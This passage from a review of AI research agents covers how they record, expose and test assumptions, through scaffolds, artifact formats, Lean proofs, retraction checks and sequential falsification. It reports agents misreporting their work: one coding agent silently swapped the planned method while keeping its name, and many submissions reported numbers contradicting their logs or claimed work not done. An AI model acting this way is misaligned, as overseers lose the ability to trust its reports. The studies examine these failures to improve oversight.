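The EpiCompass scaffold stores hypotheses as executable formulas. After each experiment, it replays every hypothesis against all the data so far and labels each pairing as support, conflict or neutral. The model reads the labels and assigns the hypotheses probabilities that add up to 1. The scaffold also records unexplained conflicts as directions to explore, samples four candidates whenever the agent requests a new hypothesis, and shows the agent the entire record before it commits to an answer.

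Yu and colleagues compared EpiCompass with three other scaffolds on three benchmarks, using three models and the same experimental limits for every scaffold. EpiCompass did best throughout, and its relative gain in accuracy over the strongest alternative reached 21.0% on a benchmark about enzyme reactions and 19.9% on one about altered physical laws. The alternatives included Hypothesis Search, which also samples four candidates, and Popper, which also tests a hypothesis before submission, so neither feature alone accounts for the gain. Removing parts of EpiCompass showed that candidate selection, belief updates and the final check all contributed.

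This is reasonable evidence that keeping track of beliefs can improve accuracy, and it shows that a scaffold can matter more than one would expect from the 1.5% figure. The result does not carry over directly to HEP, which was not tested. In EpiCompass, software can run a hypothesis against the data, whereas HEP leaves the agent to judge what a result means. EpiCompass also makes additional model calls, which the experimental limits did not equalise. The benchmarks test whether an agent abandons a law that its measurements contradict, but not what it does with its conclusions when a measurement they used is later withdrawn.

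### The Agent-Native Research Artifact

While HEP's registry tracks hypotheses, the Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), which Liu and colleagues propose as a replacement for the research paper, covers a whole project. It is a directory of plain-text files in four parts: the claims and planned experiments, the code and settings, the raw results, and a branching history of the investigation. Each claim has a statement, a status, a description of what would falsify it, pointers to the experiments behind it, and the other claims it depends on. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which adds automatic tests to the format, also lists a field for the conditions under which a claim applies. The paper notes that these fields help a reader find the supporting work but do not specify a check a program could run to decide whether the evidence passes.

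The history keeps failed attempts as "dead ends", each with its hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. Liu and colleagues kept an ARA for their own paper, and one of its dead ends concerns the format itself. After they added material to some artifacts, agents became worse at answering questions about failed experiments. Their hypothesis was that cutting boilerplate code would bring accuracy back to about 80%, but it stayed at 57.5%. The lesson was that even 200 extra lines of well-organised text could make the record of failures too hard to find.

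The Live Research Manager is a set of instructions that a researcher loads into an ordinary coding agent, which then writes the artifact during the project. At the end of each session, the agent scans the conversation, tool outputs and code changes for events such as decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction. It tags each event as the researcher's idea or the AI's, and an AI suggestion keeps its tag until the researcher confirms it. Observations that do not yet fit a category go into a staging area.

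The manager moves an observation out of staging when it finds a sign that the researcher considers the matter settled. The researcher may have endorsed the observation, an experiment may have resolved it, or later work may depend on it. The manager also accepts as a sign that the conversation has moved to another topic for five turns and left no question open. This last rule is risky for assumptions. If someone remarks early on that the test set of D looks clean and nobody brings it up again, the manager could promote the remark to a formal entry even though nobody has checked for duplicates.

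When a new observation contradicts an existing entry, the manager flags both and leaves the decision to the researcher. He and Liu point out that an ARA can still contain an experiment in which a method helped and a later one in which the benefit disappeared, with no record of how the two are related. The later experiment might expose a flaw in the earlier one, which would undermine the original claim, or it might concern a different population, which would only limit the claim's scope.

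Claims in an ARA have no dedicated field for assumptions, although the instructions for converting existing papers tell the agent to look for them. The agent could write assumption P into the conditions of claim C, but it would be better to register P as a claim and list it among C's dependencies, because other claims about D could then refer to the same entry.

In tests, agents answered 93.7% of 450 questions correctly from ARAs, compared with 72.4% from conventional papers and code. The gap was widest for questions about failed attempts, where agents scored 81.4% with ARAs and 15.7% without them. The conventional material contained almost nothing about failures, so this result shows mainly that ARAs preserved this information and that agents could find it. Agents might have done as well with a plain text file containing the same information.

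Agents also had more success reproducing published experiments from ARAs (64.4% against 57.4%, with harder tasks weighted more heavily). But Liu and colleagues built those ARAs using expert checklists of what each reproduction required. The judge scored the attempts against the same checklists, which the other agents did not see, so some of the advantage may come from the extra information rather than the format. All the artifacts in these tests were also converted from finished work, so the results do not show how much the Live Research Manager captures during a project.

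### A record of decisions

HEP and ARA leave much of the recording to an agent. Trattner (2026) makes a more modest proposal for human researchers who use AI. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (PLOS Biology, December 3, 2026), Trattner observes that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. Because AI systems now help decide what to study, Trattner argues that researchers should keep a short record of those choices as they work, so that others can check them.

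Current practice seems to fall well short of this. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking*, a summary of a talk, reports on a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested, or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. *Disclosure is not documentation* recommends a structured record that includes the task, the tool, the type of prompt, what happened to the output and how a person verified it. Under the scheme in *TRACE* (2026), the record lists the agent's consequential choices, and a named researcher accepts, returns or refuses the work in their own words.

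Such records are better at capturing deliberate choices than unnoticed assumptions. Using version Q of the preprocessing code was a choice, so a decision record could include it, and a researcher who later learned of a bug in Q could find the studies it affected. The agent assumed P without ever considering that the test and training sets might overlap, so a list of decisions would probably omit P.

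Two formats have a place to record assumptions. The ledger that Kumar and colleagues designed lists premises alongside the support sets for a claim. Lara, a language by He and Liu for writing research arguments that a program can check, lets an author declare an assumption as a premise of an argument.

| Format | What it stores | Who writes it | Explicit place for assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEP | Hypotheses, predictions, beliefs, evidence, verdicts and parent hypotheses | The agent, through tools during the run | No |
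| ARA | Claims, code, settings, raw results, decisions and dead ends | An agent after each session, or when converting finished work | Not in the claim entry, which has fields for conditions and for other claims |
| Decision record | Choices that AI shaped | The researcher, during the work | Its subject is choices |
| Kumar and colleagues' ledger | Claims, support sets and other dependencies | The agent, by registering each item | Yes, as premises |
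| Lara | Claims, evidence, arguments and objections | An author or agent, by declaring each item | Yes, as premises |

Even an explicit field stays empty if the agent never thinks of the assumption.

### The price of recording more

A fuller record need not take many more tokens (the units of text a model processes) to read. Agents working from ARAs used an average of 114,000 tokens per question, compared with 109,000 for agents working from papers and code. An ARA opens with an index of about 500 tokens, so an agent can load only the files it needs. Liu and colleagues consider the overhead of writing the record negligible because the conversation between researcher and agent already exists as text, though an agent still has to process every session.

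The harder problem is that each added entry makes the others easier for an agent to overlook, as the dead end about the 200 lines illustrates. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that human experts may also find verbose agent logs illegible, which would weaken oversight of the research even if the record were complete.

A record of earlier work can also narrow an agent's search. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five open-ended programming and machine-learning tasks, with either an ARA that included earlier agents' failures or a conventional write-up. With the ARA, the agent made a useful first move sooner on every task and finished ahead on three. But on a task to speed up a calculation, it kept to a design that the ARA recommended. The agent with the write-up compressed the input to 8-bit integers, which the ARA did not mention, and finished ahead.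 On the two tasks where Sonnet 4.6 did worse with the ARA, the older Sonnet 4.5 did better with it than with the write-up. These results show that a record can hold a strong model back, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often.

Recording less can also lead agents to repeat failed work. In one of the five tasks, the agent without the ARA tried an approach after 19 minutes and abandoned it when it failed. After 350 minutes it tried the same approach again, apparently having forgotten the first attempt. The ARA listed that approach as a dead end. Liu and colleagues also analysed 24,008 agent runs collected by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and found that 90.2% of the money went to runs that fell short of the reference score. They do not regard all of this as waste, since failed runs show later agents what to avoid. Better records could save only the money spent repeating failures,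 so 90.2% is an upper limit on the savings.

When an agent has to revise its conclusions, a record that is too short usually causes more trouble than one that is too long. The agent can skip entries it does not need, but if the record omits which preprocessing version produced a number, the agent may be unable to work that out months later. This favours storing a lot and showing the agent only what is relevant to its current task. Liu and colleagues suggest hiding parts of the history from stronger models, or marking each entry with the type of model that produced it. The marking is useful because a recorded dead end is also a conclusion that depends on an assumption, namely that the approach failed because it was bad and not because the model that tried it was too weak.

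## Bringing unstated assumptions into the record

An assumption may be missing from an agent's record because the agent never noticed it was making a choice. In other cases, the agent has the relevant fact in its notes but does not record that a conclusion depends on it, because it does not see the connection.

### A correction the agents had already read

In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce *The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way*, a 2022 paper about old stars near the centre of the galaxy. Every run recovered the main qualitative finding, that stars with few heavy elements cluster towards the centre. But the agents could not reproduce the paper's estimate of how widely those stars spread, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years).

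The published method left three choices open: which stars to include, whether to exclude the region close to the galactic plane, and whether to correct a known offset in the parallaxes. A parallax is the small apparent shift of a star as the Earth orbits the Sun, and astronomers use it to calculate the star's distance. There were three options for the first choice and two for each of the others, which made 12 possible analyses. The team fixed all 12 before running any and did not use the published figure to choose among them. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one came close to the published 2.70.

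All twelve analyses were defensible, so an agent that ran just one would have seen no sign of a problem. The analysis that matched included the parallax correction, which was +0.02 milliarcseconds. A correction this small matters for distant stars because distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in milliarcseconds. A star at the galactic centre, about 8 kiloparsecs away, has a parallax of only 0.125 milliarcseconds, so adding 0.02 reduces its estimated distance from 8.0 to 6.9 kiloparsecs.

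The agents had read the correction in the original paper and had run the calculation that needed it, but they did not connect the two until they saw from the twelve results how much the correction mattered. If astronomers later revised the correction, an agent whose record omitted it would have no reason to revisit its estimate.

Varying a choice to see whether the result changes can therefore reveal an unregistered dependency, but only among choices that somebody has listed. Wang and colleagues never explained why the selection rule in the paper gave nearly 30,000 stars when the published analysis used 18,000 to 20,000. The analysis that matched may not be the one the original team ran. Twelve results spread over 1.4 kiloparsecs could easily include one near 2.70 by chance, and Wang and colleagues warn that matching a published number does not show that an agent has recovered the reasoning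 behind it.

They also examined thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*. In eleven, an agent could not derive the reported number from the public materials without making a choice the paper left open. One paper, for instance, does not give the number of angular bins it used. The sample is small, and deciding what counts as an ambiguity takes some judgment, although a human expert reviewed every item. Still, the result suggests that an agent building on published work will regularly have to fill gaps with assumptions, which it should record.

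### Defaults and drift

Some assumptions come from habits a model acquired in training. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning idea from proposal to paper, three of which failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. In a project on the card game Hanabi, the model kept installing a well-known DeepMind library that is no longer maintained. The researchers told it to use an alternative, but when an unrelated error occurred, it attributed the error to the new library and went back to the old one. In a project on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, the agent loaded columns called "Prompt" and "Response" from a dataset whose fields had a different structure.

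In another project, the code ran a different method from the one in the plan. The agent was supposed to combine a learned model of an uncertain environment with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of actions. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of its steps. The coding agent treated the slowness as a fault and rewrote the program as an actor-critic method, a simpler approach in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. The project was still called "Stochastic-DTS", after the differentiable tree search it no longer contained, so anyone who relied on the name would have credited the results to the wrong method.

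A separate evaluation agent caught this mismatch and recommended documenting the change. Comparing the plan with the code is a practical way to find such assumptions if the plan is specific enough for the code to contradict it. The coding agent also often made up values for hyperparameters (settings that training does not adjust) instead of looking them up in the plan, which left the experimental conditions unclear. Trehan and Chopra put the settings in a configuration file and referred to it in every task prompt, but the agent still sometimes ignored its instructions.

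A specialist would probably have questioned other assumptions. One, in a research plan, was that Dreamer, a method that learns a model of its environment, could be trained on a fixed dataset, when it needs to keep gathering new experience. Agents also went ahead with a comparison even though the baseline was performing 95% below established benchmarks. Such a comparison depends on a working baseline, much as claim C depends on correct preprocessing. Trehan and Chopra attribute errors like these partly to the literature, which presents polished final configurations and omits the practical knowledge needed to reach them.

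The study covers only four projects and has no systematic counts, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often. Its models are also more than a year old. Newer models may have more current information about libraries, but any model's information will be out of date on some points. A default also won't appear in the record unless something forces the agent to write it down.

### An average that hides a reversal

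An assumption can also be built into the score that an agent tries to improve. An agent that always keeps the candidate with the highest average assumes that raising the average does not seriously worsen results on any important part of the data. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, report a case in which this was false. Their agent was improving the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in different regions of the world. Two versions of its formula had overall scores of 0.6774 and 0.6767, a difference within the noise of the evaluation. In boreal (far northern) forests, however, the higher-scoring version lowered the score by 0.086 and the other by only 0.004.

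A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are ten regions of equal weight, one of them boreal. The boreal changes below are the real ones, and the others are invented:

| Version | Change in each of the other nine regions | Change in the boreal region | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +0.016 | −0.086 | (9 × 0.016 − 0.086) / 10 = +0.0058 |
| Gentle | +0.006 | −0.004 | (9 × 0.006 − 0.004) / 10 = +0.0050 |

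The aggressive version is better on average by 0.0008 but worse in the boreal region by 0.082, about a hundred times as much. Claim C could have the same problem if M beat the baseline on D overall but did much worse on one class of examples.

Srinivasan and Paragiri address this with a monitoring program outside the agent. For each serious candidate, the program requires an account of where the candidate helps, where it does harm, and what distinguishes those cases. A second model, which did not produce the candidate, judges the account. In this run, the second model rejected the higher-scoring version and accepted the gentler one. The monitor can also reopen a run after the agent has declared it finished, which an instruction in the original prompt cannot do.

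The standard prompt already required regional checks, yet an agent using it without the monitor still made results worse in the boreal regions. Srinivasan and Paragiri present their main result as a single clean example, so it does not show how often a monitor would change the outcome. The method also depends on someone choosing the right groups, since a breakdown by region would not reveal a formula that fails in one season across all regions.

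### Splitting a hypothesis into assumptions

An agent can also search for assumptions in a hypothesis before running any experiment. Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several Gemini-based agents propose and criticise hypotheses, does this in a step called deep verification (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). A reviewing agent breaks the hypothesis into assumptions and each assumption into more basic ones, then judges each statement by itself, without the surrounding context. If one is false, the agent decides whether the hypothesis depends on it fundamentally or could survive a revision.

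The published example concerns amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. In most patients, a protein called TDP-43 leaves the nucleus of these cells and forms clumps. Co-Scientist proposed that stress on the cell chemically modifies Nup98 and Nup62, two proteins in the pores of the nucleus. Under this hypothesis, the modified proteins then hold TDP-43 at the pore, which disrupts traffic in and out of the nucleus.

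Deep verification turned this into a list of assumptions. It split the assumption that the two pore proteins interact with TDP-43 into "Nup98 can interact with TDP-43" and the same claim for Nup62, so that evidence about one could not be counted as evidence about the other. It also identified an assumption the hypothesis had not mentioned, that the stress is strong enough to significantly change where TDP-43 is found.

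The example then shows how the agent evaluated one assumption, that cellular stress induces protein modifications such as phosphorylation, which attaches a phosphate group, and O-GlcNAcylation, which attaches a sugar. The agent described several well-established cases of stress causing phosphorylation. It noted that some studies find an increase in O-GlcNAcylation under stress and others a decrease. It concluded that the evidence strongly supported the assumption.

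That verdict may be fair for the general statement, but the hypothesis depends on a more specific claim, that stress modifies Nup98 and Nup62. In an ordinary review of the full hypothesis, the agent had called this claim plausible but in need of experimental verification. Removing the context replaced an untested assumption with a broader one that was easier to support. The conclusion also omitted the conflicting evidence about the sugar, which matters because the proposed mechanism needs more of the sugar and would fail if stress usually produced less.

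Judging assumptions in isolation prevents a persuasive overall story from making a weak step look stronger, but it can miss problems in how the steps fit together. For example, two assumptions might each be true in a different type of cell and never hold in the same one. Small doubts also accumulate. If a hypothesis needs six independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. An agent could reduce the loss of detail by checking, after each verdict, whether the statement it tested is as specific as the one the hypothesis requires.

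Co-Scientist has another form of deep verification that keeps more of the context. In one example, the agent asked why blocking two receptors with the drug reparixin should be enough to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer that has many ways of getting round a single blocked pathway. The question exposed the assumption that the drug would be sufficient on its own, which a list of separate facts might not contain. The agent conceded that many patients would probably need a combination of drugs, but it accepted the research plan because the proposed experiments would test this. Some other systems require such questions for every argument.

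### Adding premises until a proof goes through

Both forms of deep verification rely on a language model to find what is missing. A proof assistant such as Lean is stricter. Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small central program, checks every step against fixed rules. The kernel rejects any step that does not follow from the stated premises, the definitions, or results already proved, even if a reader might accept the step as obvious.

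*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) uses Lean to divide the work between an agent and a person. Given a scientific question in ordinary language, the agent proposes a mathematical model, adds any missing assumptions and writes a proof of its answer, which it revises until Lean accepts it. The software then extracts the assumptions and conclusions for a human researcher to review. If the researcher rejects any of them, the agent has to revise its work.

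One of their questions concerns a box of 50 balls, each black or white. Someone has drawn ten balls without putting any back, and all ten were black. In similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. What is the probability that the next ball is black?

The mean and standard deviation do not determine the answer, because many different distributions share them. The agent therefore has to propose one. It chose a beta-binomial distribution, in which each box has its own hidden rate and each of its 50 balls is black with that probability. The hidden rates follow a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The supplied figures then give two equations:

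a / (a + b) = 0.75

0.75 × 0.25 × (a + b + 50) / (50 × (a + b + 1)) = 0.1²

The second equation gives a + b = 28.4, so a = 21.3 and b = 7.1. Under this model, each black ball drawn adds 1 to a. After ten black balls, the probability that the next is black is

(a + 10) / (a + b + 10) = 31.3 / 38.4 = 313/384 ≈ 0.815.

Lean can check this derivation, but the person has to decide whether a beta-binomial distribution reasonably describes the boxes and whether the proof treats the draws as random and without replacement. An informal solution could easily leave both points unstated.

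Medvedev and colleagues gave this question and three others to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which worked independently. Both produced accepted proofs for all four. On the question about the balls, the researcher had to read 23 of the 363 lines in Claude's proof and 24 of the 289 in GPT's. The most for any task was 97 of 428 lines, for an estimate of the fish population in a lake. This considerably reduces the reading, but the researcher has to understand both the subject and Lean, and a single line can contain a difficult scientific judgment. The tasks were also much simpler than most research.

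### What a proof checker can and cannot establish

A formal proof must state every premise it uses, so writing one often reveals assumptions left unstated in an informal argument. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) gives the example of kinematics, the mathematics of motion, where the formal version has to state that certain functions are differentiable. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) shows a paper's author each premise of a Lean theorem beside the assumption in the paper that it represents, and marks any premise that the text leaves implicit.

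The same strictness can expose mistakes. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026) reports an error in the main theorem of a published physics paper on when a certain theory of the Higgs field is stable. Nothing in the literature had suggested the theorem was wrong, and the error was found only during the attempt to formalise it.

But Lean exposes only the premises that a particular formal statement needs. Whether it exposes assumption P, that the test and training sets do not overlap, therefore depends on how the agent formalises the comparison behind claim C. If the agent states the conclusion as "M's recorded accuracy is higher than the baseline's", the proof requires only the two recorded accuracies. If the agent instead states that M will be more accurate on new data, Lean will reject the proof until the agent adds a premise connecting performance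 on the test set to performance on new data. A reviewer who examines that premise has a reason to ask about overlap.

Lean has no access to the original question, so it cannot check the translation. In the balls example, 0.1 is the standard deviation of the actual fraction of black balls in each box. This fraction varies partly because the hidden rates differ and partly through chance in filling each box. If the agent had mistaken 0.1 for the standard deviation of the hidden rates alone, it would have gotten a + b = 17.75 and a final probability of about 0.840. The algebra would still be correct, so Lean would accept the proof. A person would have to catch the misreading in the lines set aside for review.

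Lean also cannot check whether a premise is true. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* presents a verified proof of BET theory, a standard account of how gases stick to surfaces. When one of the researchers described the proof to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate". The proof was valid, but the theory does not match experiments in many settings. Similarly, Lean could use P as a premise but could not search D for duplicates. If the premises contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, so a valid proof is no evidence that its conclusion is true of the world.

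Running two agents independently provides a partial check. Medvedev and colleagues also asked how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. Claude estimated about 22 minutes, while GPT's main estimate was 30 to 32. Both proofs were valid, so the difference had to come from the agents' assumptions or how they set up the question. For example, Claude ignored the heat stored in the mug, while GPT included it. A reviewer can find such differences by comparing two short lists of assumptions. But both agents assumed a room temperature of 20 °C, so a comparison would not have drawn attention to that assumption.

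### How many assumptions go unnoticed

Nobody has a complete list of the assumptions behind a real scientific claim, so it is hard to measure what these methods miss. Medvedev and colleagues report how much a person had to read, but not how many relevant assumptions were missing from that material. The main evaluations of Co-Scientist rate whole hypotheses rather than whether its lists of assumptions are complete.

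The most direct measurement comes from a software engineering study. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026) examined architecture decision records, short documents in which programmers explain a design choice. A decision depends on an earlier one if reversing the earlier one would force the team to review it. For example, the team working on the British government's publishing software decided to save every revision of a document in the application's own database. This depends on an earlier decision to keep a local store of data, but the record of the later decision never mentions the earlier one.

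For 60 decisions, two Claude models searched the earlier records for such dependencies. They agreed on 61 dependencies and both classed 16 of these as implicit, meaning the later document did not refer to the earlier one. The researchers then tested other systems against these labels. A word-matching program found only 2 of the 16. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, found about 11 when it answered directly and 15 when it reasoned first.

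Finding 15 out of 16 is encouraging, but reasoning also led the model to suggest more dependencies, and the share that were correct fell from 68% to 62%. When the researchers let the word-matching program make as many suggestions as the model, its recall of implicit dependencies rose by 69% as much as the model's had. The improvement from reasoning was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The list of 16 may also be incomplete, since the Claude models were instructed to leave out any dependency they were unsure about. When Sandulu and colleagues repeated the labelling with one example removed from the instructions, 4 of the 16 did not reappear.

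The task was also easier than finding an assumption that nobody has written down, because the model chose from a list of at most 40 earlier decisions. This is closer to connecting the parallax correction to the distance calculation than to thinking of P for the first time. Tests based on everyday arguments can offer even fewer choices. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) uses two benchmarks that each supply two candidate premises, so a system only has to pick the one that fits.

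Another approach is to take a complete problem and remove or alter something it needs. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 274 mathematical, logical and everyday problems with missing or conflicting premises. None of the models it lists did well on all six types of change. Several handled a missing number relatively well, but narrowed conditions and altered qualifiers remained difficult. This is probably because a missing number prevents the calculation, whereas a model can often calculate an answer without detecting that a condition has changed. P is of the more difficult kind, because an agent can compute every accuracy on D without checking whether the test set is clean.

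## Checks that reveal a failed assumption

An agent that has recorded assumption P still has to find out whether P is true. Several events during a run can show that an assumption has failed, and different checks catch them:

| What happens | Check that catches it | Example for claim C |
|---|---|---|
| A new result contradicts a recorded claim | Compare each result with what the claims predict | The baseline beats M on freshly collected documents |
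| A test of the code or data fails | Run such tests directly, and again after any change | A search finds copies of D's test pages in the training set |
| Someone retracts or corrects a source | Look up every cited source, and repeat the lookup later | The creators of D publish a correction to its labels |
| Two recorded items cannot both be true | Compare entries with each other and with the files they describe | The draft names version Q of the preprocessing code, but the log of E2 names an older one |

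A direct test of the code or data is the most informative check because it points to a particular assumption, while a contradiction shows only that something is wrong. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how the chemist Sebastian Pios used an AI model to predict boiling points. The predictions kept differing from the values in a reference database dating back more than 75 years. Pios assumed the model was wrong, but the original literature showed that the errors were in the database. An agent that always trusted the reference would have discarded correct predictions.

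### Repeated answers and recorded evidence

A common check, known as self-consistency, is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. This reduces random errors. Suppose an agent judges five times whether M beats the baseline, and each judgment has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that P is false, which would make all five judgments wrong. The majority is now wrong about 15% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.058), and asking more times cannot bring this below 10%.

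Repeating a calculation has the same weakness. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote follow-ups to scientific papers. One agent confirmed that a quantum simulation converged and conserved energy. It later found an error in a constant coefficient and noted that neither check could have caught it. Refining a simulation brings it closer to the exact solution of whatever equation the program contains, even if that equation is wrong.

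AI judges can also be consistent without being right. Lee and colleagues had two models grade the same 52 submissions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 for 57.7%, so the team chose Astra as its judge. They then compared Astra's verdicts with scientists' criticisms. When the grading criteria covered a criticism, Astra always agreed with the scientist about whether a submission had met its goal, but agreed only about two-thirds of the time about its scientific quality and impact.

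The agent can also check a claim against its records by looking up whether the number in the draft appears in the log and whether the code carries out the method in the text. Of the 135 submissions in *Into the Unknown*, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, 90 had a mismatch between paper and code, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Asking the agent again whether its conclusion was correct would not reliably expose any of these problems.

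Even a perfect match with the records does not test P, because every recorded run may have used the same contaminated dataset. To test P, the agent has to examine D itself.

### Retracted sources

Retractions happen outside the run, so an agent learns of them only by looking, and a model's memory is a poor substitute. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three offline open-weight models on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified the articles as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases, and when they did recognise a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. Only 28 of 34,070 valid articles were wrongly flagged as retracted. An agent therefore has good reason to follow up when a model reports a retraction, but can infer almost nothing when the model reports none.

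Models seldom flag retractions or serious concerns about an article unprompted. In *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Khedkar reports on an earlier experiment in which Thelwall's team asked ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 retracted or disputed articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or serious concern, and most of the articles received high scores.

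Access to a search engine helps tools catch retractions, but unevenly. MIT Technology Review asked several research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to beSpacific, Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay found that some tools flagged a well-publicised retraction, and points to uploaded PDFs of retracted papers as another case that tools can miss. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) concluded that no free tool could reliably detect or exclude retracted studies. ChatGPT-4 was the most consistent tool they tested (97.2%), and Microsoft Copilot gave the most accurate topic overviews (87%).

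In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell articles. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. DeepSeek may have failed to identify the articles, since the researchers say ChatGPT was best at identifying them. All these studies tested chatbots and search tools, many of which newer versions have replaced, with questions chosen to lead to retracted work, so they do not show how often a research agent would rely on such work in an ordinary project.

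Fortunately, the check itself is simple. A scaffold can look up every source in the records of Retraction Watch and Crossref without asking the model anything. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes using the same records to score AI research systems:

R = 1 − (retracted works used as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If there are no supporting citations, the denominator is 1. An agent with 20 supporting citations, one of them retracted, scores 0.95. The score is the same whether the retracted paper supplied the baseline for claim C or a remark in the introduction, so it is useful for comparing systems, but an agent can't use it to determine how much of its work the retraction affects.

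### Tests that could break a claim

An agent can also test a claim before there is any sign of a problem, by working out what should be observable if the claim is false and checking for it. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, ICML 2025) describes POPPER, a system that automates this. In one example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein immune cells use as a signal, and the null hypothesis is that it does not.

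In POPPER, one agent derives a testable implication. For instance, if ZAP70 has nothing to do with IL-2, its activity should not correlate with that of genes in the IL-2 pathway. A second agent tests this and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no such correlation. POPPER then converts the p-value into an e-value.

An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout on a one-pound bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. Nobody can expect to profit from such bets if the null hypothesis is true, so a large payout is evidence against it. POPPER's conversion is

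e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

It multiplies the e-values from successive tests, as if staking all the winnings on the next bet:

E = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ

POPPER accepts the hypothesis if E reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate the researcher will tolerate. If the null hypothesis is true, the average of E is at most 1. Because E is also never negative, the probability that it reaches 1/α is then at most α. This limit holds even if the agent looks at each result before deciding whether to run another test, a practice that would invalidate many ordinary ways of combining p-values.

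The published figures for ZAP70 fit κ = 0.5, which simplifies the conversion to e = 0.5/√p:

| Test | p | e | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between ZAP70 and IL-2 pathway proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Variants that affect ZAP70 activity | Test failed | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Rare ZAP70 variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

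The failed test appears here as p = 1, which the published total of 30.78 implies. That total exceeds the threshold of 10 set by α = 0.1, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. The first test found nothing and halved the running total, but the second and fourth raised it by more than enough to compensate.

POPPER's falsification experiments can falsify only the null hypothesis. If the evidence for a claim never reaches the threshold, the claim remains unvalidated rather than refuted. In the main evaluation, POPPER accepted only 58% to 64% of true hypotheses, so an agent should not withdraw a claim merely because POPPER did not accept it.

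### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The most demanding is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the narrower null hypothesis in every test is also true. This can fail for claim C, where the main null hypothesis might be that M is no better than the baseline on new documents, and the narrower one that the two are equally accurate on D. If D's test set overlaps its training set, M could score higher on D by memorising more of it, yet be no better on new documents. The guarantee therefore needs P. Without it, three tests on separate parts of D, each with p = 0.01, would each give an e-value of 5. Multiplying them would compound the error, giving a product of 125, and POPPER would accept the false claim on seemingly strong evidence.

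POPPER screens out unsuitable tests by having a model rate how strongly each one follows from the main hypothesis. Huang and colleagues measured the benefit by shuffling the columns of their datasets, which made the null hypothesis true and every acceptance an error. With a target of 10%, the error rate on hypotheses about IL-2 was 8.2% with this screening and 34% without it. The model was somewhat lenient, rating 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied, while human raters passed 77%. Shuffling also removes confounding and other systematic biases from the data, so these error rates mostly measure protection against chance and irrelevant tests. They could be higher on real data with a flaw like the overlap in D.

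The second assumption is that each e-value remains valid given all the information the agents already have. POPPER gives the agent that designs tests the names and descriptions of the data but not the values. That precaution fails if the model was trained on the dataset and has memorised which tests will succeed, so Huang and colleagues recommend data that are unlikely to have been in the training set. Skipping tests that fail to produce a result can also bias the total if tests tend to fail when their results would have been unfavourable. The third assumption is that the decision to stop depends only on data the agents have already used.

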